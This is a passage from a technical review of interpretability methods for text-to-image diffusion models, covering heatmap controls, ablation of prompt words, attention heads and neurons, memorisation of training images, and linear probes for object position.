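Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model they audited failed at least one of the three tests, while the trained classifiers passed all three. Their classifier figures cover the masks and a related test that restores the highlighted pixels, but not the boxes or the patch correlations. These figures are enough to show that the scoring can detect a map that points to the right area. A failed test shows a problem with the heatmap, not necessarily with the model. CheXagent, a specialist model whose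 attention they could not read, relied on the radiologist's box in one collection of X-rays but not in another.

For a generated person, the equivalent control is to move the figure's outline to another part of the frame, or resize it, and measure the overlap again. Failing this control would be serious, as it was for MedGemma, but passing it would prove less, because figures tend to appear in similar parts of the picture. A map with a fixed patch near the centre would overlap more with a central figure than with an outline moved to the corner, even though the patch doesn't depend on the picture.

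Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, show how large this effect can be. They took 200 photographs in which AI tools had edited one area and made heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images. They scored each map by average precision, which is high when the edited pixels have the highest values. Their best map scored 0.466, while the same blob in the centre of every photograph scored 0.462 and random values scored 0.170. The best map would have looked very good if compared only with random values. They also checked whether each map's highest point fell inside the edited area. An edge detector did best on this measure among the maps available for every photograph, with 65.0%.

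In a causal test, Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions that each map highlighted. For twelve of the seventeen maps, this lowered the detector's score by clearly more than blurring the regions from a random map did. The two simple controls, the central blob and the edge map, were not among the twelve. But with an earlier detector, which classed 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one. Filling the regions with a flat colour instead of blurring them also reversed the result for one family of maps.

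### Blank and swapped pictures

Another control keeps the question the same and changes the picture. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a way of making heatmaps for vision-language models without looking inside them. It cuts a picture into 8 rows and 8 columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the object in question is there. The value of each cell is

M(i, j) = (probability of "yes" for row i) × (probability of "yes" for column j)

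If the probability is 0.9 for the third row and 0.8 for the fifth column, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. Because of this multiplication, when there are two matching objects, the method also wrongly lights up the two empty cells where the row of one crosses the column of the other.

To test the maps, the researchers asked the model to point to the object in the whole picture. They then calculated the AUC, here the probability that the map gives a higher value to the cell with that point than to a random cell. The AUC was 0.824 on 800 pictures. When they kept the points but made the maps from a blank picture, it fell to 0.500, which is chance level. When they used a picture from another example instead, it was 0.475.

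The method nearly guarantees the blank result, since identical strips get identical answers. The swapped picture is a better control because it contains real objects. A map that always favoured an object's usual place would still have scored above chance, so the fall to 0.475 suggests that these maps depended on the picture shown.

Attention did not do as well against a simple guess about location. When each map was reduced to a single point, the point from attention's best layer fell inside the object's true box in 40.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for always choosing the centre of the picture and 67.5% for *AnswerMap*. *AnswerMap*'s maps also passed a causal test. Covering their eight highest cells, an eighth of the picture, changed 53.4% of the model's correct answers to questions about text in photographs, compared with 18.8% for the cells that attention ranked highest and 8.2% for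 random cells.

Both picture controls could work on a generator. To swap pictures, a researcher can generate two pictures from the same prompt with different seeds and compare the map from one with the figure in the other. If the overlap is almost as high as with the figure in the map's own picture, the map gives little information about either picture beyond where such figures usually stand.

For a blank control, the researcher could add noise to a plain grey image, run one denoising step with the prompt, and read the map for "person". Averaging the maps over many fresh noise grids would cancel the effect of any one grid. The grey image contains no figure, so a body-shaped patch that remained after averaging would have to come from the model and the prompt. It would suggest a fixed layout or a very narrow location prior. A flat map would be less informative, because a stored layout might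 appear only after several steps have begun forming the picture.

### The average silhouette

Swapping in one other picture is a noisy control because its figure may stand in an unusual place. An average silhouette is less noisy. A researcher can make one by adding up the silhouettes of people in many generated pictures, much as Ban and colleagues added up their object masks, and then keeping the cells that figures cover most often. The picture under test must be left out of the average, or the control will include that picture's own figure.

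Suppose the heatmap for "person" marks 100 cells, the figure covers 100 cells, and they share 60. Their union is 140 cells, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. Now suppose an average silhouette of 100 cells shares 55 with the same figure. Their union is 145 cells, so the IoU is 55/145, or 0.38. Because the silhouette was made without using this picture, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence about this picture.

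The silhouette has to be the same size as the marked part of the heatmap. A 200-cell silhouette that happened to contain the whole figure would have an IoU of 0.50 and beat the heatmap only because it was larger.

The comparison is much more informative when the picture has an unusual layout. If the figure stands at the far right, the average silhouette might share only 10 cells with the figure.

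| Position of the figure | IoU of heatmap and figure | IoU of average silhouette and figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place | 60/140 = 0.43 | 55/145 = 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Far right | 60/140 = 0.43 | 10/190 = 0.05 | 0.38 |

The heatmap scores 0.43 in both rows, but only the second row shows that it followed the figure. The test set should therefore include figures in many positions and poses, and the researcher should report the difference for each group as well as the average IoU.

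One picture is not enough to establish a difference as small as 0.05. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across pictures, 9 pictures give a standard error of 0.033 and a 95% interval that includes zero. With 25 pictures, the standard error is 0.02 and the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. Near-copies of a scene should count as one picture. Kuturin and colleagues found that counting them separately made some of their intervals too narrow.

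The choice of pictures to average determines what the control removes. An average over many seeds shows the usual place and shape of a person in that model's pictures. An average over pictures from the same seed as the test picture, but with other objects in the prompt, also includes the effect of the initial noise. If the same-seed silhouette matches the figure much better than the many-seed silhouette, the noise probably determined the figure's position.

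The same silhouette can help to detect a fixed outline. If a heatmap for the far-right picture shared 80 cells with the average silhouette (IoU 0.67) and only 15 with the actual figure (IoU 0.08), it would have stayed in the usual place while the figure moved. That would rule out tracing as the source of the patch, but either a location prior or a memorised picture could produce it. A map that follows the figure passes this control even if it only traces the figure.

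## What does removing words, attention heads or neurons show?

Ablation gives more direct evidence of causes than comparing a heatmap with a control. The researcher removes a word from the prompt or part of the network, such as an attention head, and generates the picture again from the same seed. If the figure disappears, the removed part affected it. It is harder to tell whether that effect came from a semantic mechanism or a memorised layout, because both depend on the prompt and on particular parts of the network.

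### Removing a word

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) record Stable Diffusion's cross-attention activations during a normal run and turn them into a map for each token. They then delete one word at a time from the prompt and generate a new picture with the same seed. To find which parts of the network reacted, they compute a "spike score" that uses the divergence between how each head distributes its contributions among the tokens before and after the deletion. They report systematic patterns in where tokens act, how the picture's meaning drifts and which heads specialise.

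There are many measures of divergence. Total variation distance is easy to work out by hand, and it shows what a comparison of this kind can pick up:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all tokens, of |share before − share after|

Suppose two heads read the words "person", "walking" and "beach", and the researcher deletes "person".

| Head | Shares before | Shares after | Distance | Distance from rescaling alone |
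|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Attention shares add up to 1, so when a word is deleted, its share goes to the remaining words. Nothing else happened in head A, where "walking" and "beach" kept their ratio of 2 to 3. Head B's behaviour changed much more, but its distance is lower. If the remaining words keep their ratios, the distance always equals the deleted word's old share, so a high distance may only reflect what was already visible in the heatmap. Subtracting the last column would correct for this.

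Another limitation is that keeping the same seed isolates the effect of the text only at the start of generation. Both runs start from the same noise, so the queries are identical in the first cross-attention layer of the first step, and any change in a map there comes from the text. After that the two images drift apart, so by the later steps a head may score highly because the image is different.

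Deleting a word can also change how the other words are represented, because the text encoder lets tokens influence one another. *Follow the Flow* (2026) gives the example of "a pool by a table", where the token "pool" comes to represent a pool table. Without "table", it would presumably produce water. But in "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" carries enough information for the whole phrase, so deleting "Bridge" might change very little.

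A bright heatmap for a word doesn't reliably predict that deleting the word will change the image. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) describes edits to real photographs in which changing a word seemed to have no effect, possibly because the rest of the prompt already supplied the information. The researchers measured how much each image changed after an edit and compared this with the word's attention heatmap and its conditional mutual information, which measures the information a word provides about the image beyond what the other words provide. Conditional mutual information correlated better with the change.

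A researcher can also introduce a word partway through a run. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) describes this test on Stable Diffusion XL. The word's heatmap tended to be strong and focused when the word was added at a stage where the concept usually appeared in the final image, and was weak or diffuse otherwise. The comparison relies on example maps, and a focused map could as easily be a result of the object appearing as a cause of it.

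### The trigger objection

If deleting "person" from a prompt removes both the figure and the body-shaped patch in the heatmap, the result doesn't show whether the model relied on the word's meaning or on a memorised picture. A semantic mechanism predicts this result, but memorisation could also produce it, because a caption can trigger recall of a stored picture. If the prompt was a memorised caption, deleting "person" could break the match with that picture and remove the whole composition, including the figure.

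A word can trigger a copy without describing the copied layout. Most of the known memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", which doesn't specify where a sofa goes, but deleting that phrase might still stop the model from reproducing the layout.

Attention weights can identify the word that triggers copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) finds the highest weight each token receives anywhere in the image and flags tokens for which this value is a statistical outlier. It then scales down their attention scores to reduce copying. This method treats a spike as a symptom of memorisation, whereas Maliha and Hougen treat a spike as a sign that a head uses the deleted word. A trigger word could produce both kinds of spike.

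Adding meaningless words is a better test of the trigger explanation. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) included this among its comparisons on 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It used SSCD, a model built to detect copied images, to measure similarity to the training picture, and the CLIP score to measure how well the generated picture matched the prompt. The table gives the medians for captions that normally reproduce a whole training picture.

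| Prompt | Similarity to the training picture | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| With 1 random token added | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| With 4 random tokens added | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| With 10 random tokens added | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Adding four random tokens eliminated most of the copies, while the pictures still showed roughly what the caption described. The same change can serve as a control for the word-removal test. If a figure keeps its place and outline when the researcher adds four random tokens or deletes an unimportant adjective, and disappears only when "person" is deleted, a triggered copy is a less likely explanation. If the random tokens also disrupt the composition, a triggered copy becomes more likely.

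Any change to a prompt can slightly alter an ordinary layout, so the researcher should make the same changes to prompts with no known copies and measure how much more the suspect prompt's layout changes. For template cases, the researcher has to compare only the copied region, because similarity to the full training picture was only 0.04 before any change to the prompt.

### Silencing a few heads

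Removing a word is an imprecise test because it affects every layer, so researchers have tried to find the attention heads that matter for a concept. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave each cross-attention head a relevance value for a chosen concept, then checked the values by weakening heads in order of relevance.

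Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, took the idea to FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks of 24 heads each, or 1,368 heads in all. They define a head's sensitivity to a word as

S = the mean of the largest 5% of the weights that image places give to the word

The researchers measured sensitivity at only 5% of places in the picture, because a concept usually occupies only part of it. For the word "nude", the sensitive heads were mostly in blocks 6 to 27. Setting the weight on that word to zero in the most sensitive 5% of heads, about 68, removed the nudity. Doing the same in the least sensitive 99% did not, even though this left the word active in only about 14 heads.

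This was a very local cut, because the heads kept working and could still attend to every other token. The evidence is also limited to example images, with no count of how often the result held. Zhang and colleagues did measure attention on a larger scale. Across 1,500 prompts for 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity to the object's name.

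That figure makes the contrast between 5% and 99% less surprising. If the pattern for "nude" was similar, silencing the top 5% of heads removed over three quarters of the sensitivity, leaving less than a quarter in the other 95%. The concept might depend on those particular heads, or just on the total attention the word receives. To find out, a researcher could multiply the word's weight in every head by 0.218, which removes the same 78.2% evenly. If the concept remained after this but not after the top heads were removed, the choice of heads would matter.

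Like the attention collapse score, sensitivity ignores position, so a head can be highly sensitive to "person" even if its map never moves. Zhang and colleagues built a safety method on these findings that lowers the attention scores of words it classifies as risky. In their examples, it mainly changed the exposed areas and left the rest of the composition alone, which suggests that the word "nude" affects how a body looks more than where it stands. On 100 explicit prompts, the method reduced detected sexual content to 45.9% of the original amount. Removal was much less complete than in the example images, though the method also has to identify the risky words itself.

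### Memorised pictures have their heads too

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, looked for the heads behind copied pictures. Generators such as Stable Diffusion usually run each denoising step twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference to make the picture follow the text. Lian and colleagues compare a head's attention map in the two runs:

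semantic-control score = 1 − cosine similarity (map with the prompt, map with the empty prompt)

The score is 0 if the prompt doesn't change the pattern, and it rises as the two maps diverge. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, memorised prompts produced more high-scoring heads than ordinary prompts in the first four cross-attention layers, but the two groups looked similar in deeper layers.

This sparsity is partly due to how a high-scoring head is defined. Its score must exceed the third quartile of its layer by a certain margin, so at most a quarter of the heads in a layer can qualify. The contrast with ordinary prompts is more informative than the small number of high-scoring heads.

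The ablation is more informative still. Lian and colleagues weakened the three highest-scoring heads in a layer, the three lowest, or three at random, and measured SSCD similarity to the training picture. Weakening the top three reduced copying substantially, and more so the further they turned the heads down. The bottom three had almost no effect, while the random heads had a moderate one. Chance overlap can explain the moderate effect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, and three heads drawn at random from eight include at least one of the top three with probability

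1 − (5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6) = 0.82

Three heads out of eight is more than a third of a layer, while 68 out of 1,368 is about 5%, so "a few heads" is a much larger share in the first case.

A few influential heads were therefore found both for an ordinary concept and for copied pictures. If silencing 5% of the heads makes a silhouette vanish, that shows where the prompt acts on the picture, but the small number of heads doesn't show whether they encode a general concept of a person or a cue for one photograph. The two experiments also can't show whether the same heads encode both, because they used different models and scores.

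Even the semantic-control score doesn't separate semantic mechanisms from memorised layouts. A head that used the general meaning of "person" to place a body would also have very different maps with and without the prompt. Lian and colleagues seem to expect some overlap, because their final method avoids switching the heads off, which they say might disrupt the heads' other functions. Instead, they take the difference between a head's output with the prompt and without it, and subtract the part of the output that lies along that difference. If the output is (3, 4) with the prompt and (0, 4) without it, the difference is (3, 0), and subtracting all of that part leaves (0, 4). This preserves whatever the head does without a prompt, but the difference contains everything the prompt added, whether general meaning or a memorised cue.

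Testing each removal on varied prompts would better separate semantic mechanisms from memorised layouts. Removing a head that places people should change where people appear in many unrelated scenes. If the removal affects only the images for one caption and its near-copies, the head probably helps reproduce a memorised picture.

### High attention without a matching effect

All of these methods choose heads by their attention, which assumes that attention goes where it has an effect. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested that assumption on the tokens that receive the most attention of all. For each head and denoising step in Stable Diffusion 3, they calculated the average weight that every token received:

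m(j) = the mean, over all places and tokens i that attend, of the weight that i gives to j

The sink is the token with the highest value. In the layer where attention was most concentrated, a sink received on average about 9.5% of all attention in a sequence of several thousand tokens. Nearly all the sinks were text tokens, but the researchers did not determine which words or markers they were.

Wu and Summa then blocked attention to the sinks in that layer, using 553 prompts and keeping the same seeds. The sinks' share of attention fell below 0.001%. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, changed by −0.0005 (95% interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). Two models trained to predict human preferences showed no loss of quality, and neither did a separate model that answered questions about the pictures. Blocking the sinks only in the early steps, when they were strongest,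 also made no difference to how well the pictures matched their prompts.

The images themselves did change. Wu and Summa measured this with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. In a test on 64 prompts, they blocked every head from attending to the same token. LPIPS was 0.347 when that token was the top sink and 0.053 when it was random. With five tokens blocked, it was 0.436 for the top sinks and 0.104 for random tokens. As a check, they ran the altered code with the intervention turned off, and it produced exactly the original images.

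The random control matched the number of tokens but not the amount of attention, and a sink by definition receives far more attention than most tokens. The sixfold difference may therefore reflect the size of the disturbance more than any special role for sinks. Blocking a token with 9.5% of the attention also raises all the other weights by about 10%, so the change in the picture could come from that increase as well as from the loss of the sink.

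The more important limitation for heatmaps is that the scores don't isolate changes in layout. If blocking a sink moved a person from the left of a beach to the right, LPIPS would rise, but the CLIP score might not change, since both pictures show a person on a beach. Wu and Summa make no claim about fine composition and suggest testing it with object detectors. Their result shows that a token can receive a lot of attention without being needed for the picture's content, but the same token may still influence the layout.

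### Where attention goes and what it writes

The gap between attention and effect is easier to understand if one splits a cross-attention layer in two, as Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do. For one head, the change that cross-attention makes to the image features is

Δz = A(z, c) × (c W)

Here z stands for the image features, c for the text vectors and A for the attention weights, which are the only one of these terms that a heatmap displays. W is a fixed matrix that turns a text vector into visual features. It combines the step that computes the values with the step that writes the head's output into the image.

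Suppose that at one place in the image the start marker has an attention weight of 0.8 and "person" has 0.2. If W turns the marker into a vector of length 0.1 and "person" into one of length 5, the marker contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "person" contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1. A heatmap would make the marker look more important because it gets four times the attention, but its contribution is less than a tenth as large.

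Bae and colleagues studied what attention heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1 write into the image features. They split each head's W into components, each of which reads one direction in the text vectors and writes one direction in the image features. To find the components for a concept, they compared prompts with and without it, such as "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and "a mountain", and ranked the components by how much their contribution changed. They then removed the top-ranked components without changing the matrices that produce the attention weights.

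Removing the top 15% to 20% of components eliminated the concept in the researchers' examples, while removing more than 30% could damage the whole picture. They also ran the model with only the selected components, which produced patterns without any scene for artistic styles and complete human forms with some of their surroundings for nudity. Removing the nudity components instead produced either clothed figures or empty scenes.

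If removing the concept leaves a clothed figure, something else in the prompt or the noise was holding the body in place, whereas an empty scene means the body depended on the removed content. Bae and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred, but their intervention suggests a test that word removal can't provide. A researcher could remove what "person" adds to the image while leaving its keys alone, then check the word's heatmap. If the silhouette disappears from the map along with the figure, the map depended on image content that the word had helped create. If a body-shaped patch remains over empty sand, the map can't be tracing a figure in the image, and a fixed layout becomes a serious candidate.

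A and W are less separate in practice than in the formula, because what W adds to the image affects later queries and therefore A.

### Neurons that trigger a copy

NeMo, Hintersdorf and colleagues' method, searches for memorisation at a finer scale than heads. It looks at individual neurons in the value layers of cross-attention, which belong to the written side of Bae and colleagues' split. For each neuron it calculates how unusual the activation is under a memorised prompt:

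z = (activation under this prompt − mean activation under ordinary prompts) / standard deviation under ordinary prompts

NeMo first switches off neurons whose z is more than 5 from zero. If different seeds still lead to very similar changes at the first denoising step, a sign of memorisation, it lowers the cut-off in steps of 0.25 and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer. Once the changes differ enough between seeds, NeMo switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one by one, and keeps on its list only those that bring the similarity back.

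For whole-picture copies, the median number of neurons left on the list was 4, and in 28 cases only one was left. Switching off the listed neurons cut the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09 and hardly changed the match with the prompt. Switching off the same number of random neurons cut the similarity only to 0.80.

When Hintersdorf and colleagues silenced a few neurons in the value layers alone, the copied composition disappeared along with the copied details. This complicates the idea that keys control where things appear and values control what appears. Switching off key layers also affected memorisation, but often made the pictures match the prompt less well.

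The results for template prompts were less clear-cut. The median was 21 neurons, and about a third of these prompts needed 50 or more. The evidence that removing the neurons eliminated the template is also weaker. Similarity to the training picture was uninformative, at 0.04 before removal and 0.05 after, so the researchers compared the pictures generated with and without the neurons. That similarity was only 0.05, so the pictures changed a great deal. This doesn't show whether the copied layout changed, which is what matters when a silhouette's position is suspicious.

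Two neurons in the first value layer accounted for 17% of the whole-picture copies. One was linked to podcast covers and the other to pictures of people. A neuron linked to people in general can therefore also trigger copies of particular training pictures. Researchers might call it a concept neuron or a memorisation neuron, depending on whether they found it by studying the word "person" or by studying copies. Its effect on a given silhouette would depend on the prompt.

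Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons they located trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, such as the convolutional layers, then carry it out. The trigger objection therefore applies inside the network too, because silencing a neuron can stop a copy without removing anything from the place where the picture is stored.

### The same picture by another route

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether memorised pictures remain in a model after pruning, which permanently disables the suspect weights. Two of the researchers had led the work on NeMo. The team gave the pruned models text vectors different from those of the original captions, then repeated the test with a second pruning method, Wanda, which disables weights in the fully connected layers. The table shows the share of memorised pictures that each model reproduced in at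 least one of ten attempts.

| Model | From the original captions | From other text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 after Wanda | 0% | 53% |

To check whether a suitable text vector could make a model draw any picture, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried the same approach with training pictures that the model had not memorised. The approach reproduced none of them. So the pruned models had kept the memorised pictures and lost only the usual way of retrieving them.

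The alternative routes had little in common. For one memorised picture, the researchers collected 100 text vectors that all reproduced it, and these were scattered across the space of possible vectors. The activations they caused at the first denoising step differed from one another about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised pictures. The activations gave no sign of a single storage place, which one would expect to be active every time the picture was generated.

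They also ran NeMo and Wanda again for each text vector and measured the overlap between the lists of suspect weights as intersection over union (IoU). The overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons. It was above 0.8 in the other layers, partly because NeMo selects nothing in three of the seven layers and the measure counts two empty lists as perfect agreement. Overall, lists for the same picture agreed about as well as lists for different pictures.

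Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. Their fine-tuning results support this, since retraining all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the share of recoverable pictures to 2%, while a lighter method that trains only small added matrices failed. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because most of the text vectors correspond to nothing a user could type, and the activation comparison covers only the first denoising step, so activations that differ there could still converge in later steps.

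The result contradicts only part of *Finding NeMo*. For a given caption, switching off four neurons prevented most copies, while switching off random neurons did not. Those neurons were therefore necessary for that caption to produce that picture. It was wrong to infer from this that the neurons stored the picture.

Silencing heads under a single prompt can't establish a semantic mechanism either. Suppose silencing 68 heads removes the figure from "a person on a beach". This shows that the prompt relied on those heads, but not that the model uses them to place people in general. To test the broader claim, a researcher should silence the same heads under "a lifeguard by the sea" and "two hikers in the snow", and under prompts that imply a person without naming one, such as "a crowded platform at rush hour". If people still appear in sensible places, the model has another way of putting them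 there. If one prompt brings back the original outline in the same spot, the heads triggered a layout stored elsewhere in the network.

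## Can a probe tell a representation of an object from a code for position?

Silencing part of a network can show that a picture depends on that part, but not what information it carries. To study that information, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the network's internal activations. In work on heatmaps, the property is often whether a place in the picture belongs to an object. A probe that predicts this correctly may be using a representation of the object or a code for position, because objects tend to appear in similar parts of the frame.

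The simplest kind is the linear probe. If h is the vector of activations at one place on the grid, the probe calculates

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights for each class, b has one constant for each class, and p gives the probability of each class. Training adjusts A and b but leaves the network unchanged. With only two classes, figure and background, the formula becomes

probability of figure = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + v)))

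where w is the figure row of A minus the background row, and v is the difference between the two constants. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and v is −1, then w · h + v is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so a high score means that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. A layer may compute something that no later layer uses. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) repeats this caution for diffusion models that plan routes for cars.

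### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can also score highly by memorising. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes on the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise one for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

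| Probe | Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise almost all the random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

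The other standard safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained network, much like the scrambled-weights test for saliency maps. The two safeguards gave different results for ELMo, whose second layer beat untrained layers by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained layers relied more on recognising individual words.

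*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels create an unnatural task that is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the activations may help by making each word easy to identify. This objection matters less for questions about layout, because there researchers want to know whether the activations make each place easy to identify.

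*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two control tasks for position in language models that would be easy to adapt to pictures. One would give each cell of the grid a random label that stays the same in every picture. A probe could learn these labels only by decoding the cell's position from the activations. The other would shuffle the true labels among the pictures, separately for each cell. This preserves how often each cell contains a figure but breaks the link between the labels and particular pictures.

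The shuffled control matters because a probe can score highly from position alone. Suppose a central cell contains a figure in 80% of pictures and a corner cell in 10%. A probe that always predicts "figure" for the centre and "background" for the corner is right 85% of the time without using any information from the picture. In the language-model experiment, all 50 probes had a higher AUC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

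### Finding the object in a noisy grid

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to study whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the geometry of a scene. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps, each from a different prompt and initial noise. They discarded images that were explicit, corrupted or without depth, such as black-and-white comics, and those with no clear object. They trained the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 images and tested them on the other 371.

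The labels came from other models. TRACER, which outlines the most noticeable objects in a picture, supplied foreground masks, and MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single picture, supplied depth maps. The probes used the outputs of the self-attention layers, where places in the image exchange information with one another:

foreground mask = softmax(enlarge(W × activations))

depth map = enlarge(W × activations)

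W has two rows for the mask and one for depth. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 16 layers at each of the 15 steps. Each probe applies the same W at every place in the picture, so it can't learn by itself that objects are usually near the middle. It can use position only if the activations contain it.

They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × area in both masks / (area of one mask + area of the other)

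For a single pair of masks, a Dice of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of 0.74. For depth, they used root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Activations | Step | Foreground (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
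| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The autoencoder converts between pixels and the latent grid. Its low scores at step 5 suggest that the object was hard to find in the noisy grid, although the diffusion network's activations already gave the object's outline. In one example, the probe outlined the object at step 2, when a person could see almost nothing in the decoded image. TRACER failed on such noisy images, and MiDaS failed on one until step 11, but their failures are weaker evidence because both were built for ordinary pictures.

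A probe's success at an early step doesn't show what determined the object's position. Ban and colleagues could partly predict an object's location from the initial noise alone, so the probe at step 2 may be detecting the effect of a trigger patch in that noise.

The random-weight baseline shows that training mattered, but training could have created a position code. The baseline is also easy to beat. When Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg compared each object's mask with a copy shifted well away from it, the median Dice was still 0.46, because many of the objects were large. They thought it unlikely that a linear probe had memorised object positions, but they did not report a control for position, such as the average silhouette.

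### Moving the mask

They then tested whether the model uses the information that the probe had found. For the foreground mask, the experiment had five steps:

1. They generated an image normally and took its foreground mask.
2. They shifted the mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically, in a frame of 512 × 512 pixels.
3. They restarted generation with the same prompt and initial noise. During the first 5 of the 15 steps, they altered the activations of self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net until the probe reported the shifted mask.
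4. They let the model finish the image from the altered activations.
5. They ran TRACER on the new image and compared its mask with the shifted one.

The formula for the linear probe shows what the third step changes. Suppose a background cell has to become part of the figure, and let p be the probability of "figure" that the probe gives it. The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the activations is

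gradient = −(1 − p) × w

To lower the loss, the method moves the activations against the gradient, which adds a multiple of w, or subtracts one in cells that the figure has to leave. (This leaves out the enlargement of the mask and the optimiser's rescaling of each step.) The method therefore marks cells as foreground or background without copying the object's own features into them. If the prompt asks for a dog, the rest of the network still has to generate the dog in the newly marked cells.

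Five shifts for each of the 371 test images gave 1,855 interventions. The median Dice between the shifted mask and the object in the new image was 0.69; it would have been 0.46 if nothing had moved. The researchers also shifted the depth maps, altering all self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original depth maps.

This is good evidence against a fixed pixel layout in most of these images. The prompt and initial noise stayed the same, so a layout tied to certain pixels should have kept the object in its old place or brought it back there. The object usually moved instead. Changing the activations only in later steps could not move the object effectively, which fits other evidence that positions are settled early.

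The experiment doesn't show whether the prompt, the noise or a memorised picture set the object's position in the original run. Shifting a mask also preserves its outline, so a silhouette copied from a training image could move intact. Because the probe uses the same w for people, chairs and motorbikes, the result concerns foreground objects in general, not the concept "person".

The researchers also did not test confirmed copies separately. Their prompts came from a collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so a few images may have been memorised, but a median over 1,855 interventions would not reveal a few in which the object did not move.

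Another possibility is that w mixes information about the object with information about position. If most central cells in the training images were foreground, w might partly encode "near the centre". Adding w to a cell near the edge would then make its activations more like those of a central cell, and the model might draw the object there for that reason. We can't judge how likely this is without knowing whether the activations contain a position code.

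### Channels that carry position

Some vision models clearly have such a code. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and represent each patch by a few hundred numbers, called channels. They trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its channels. To keep ordinary cues such as a bright sky from revealing the position, they used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout, as well as 100 textures and 100 images of pure noise. The score was

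R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean position)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean position scores 0. A negative score is worse than that guess.

| Model | How it receives position | R², microscope images | R², noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Learned vector added to each patch | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 | Rotation of queries and keys | 0.97 | 0.98 |
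| Masked autoencoder | Learned vector | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | Learned vector | 0.12 | −0.06 |
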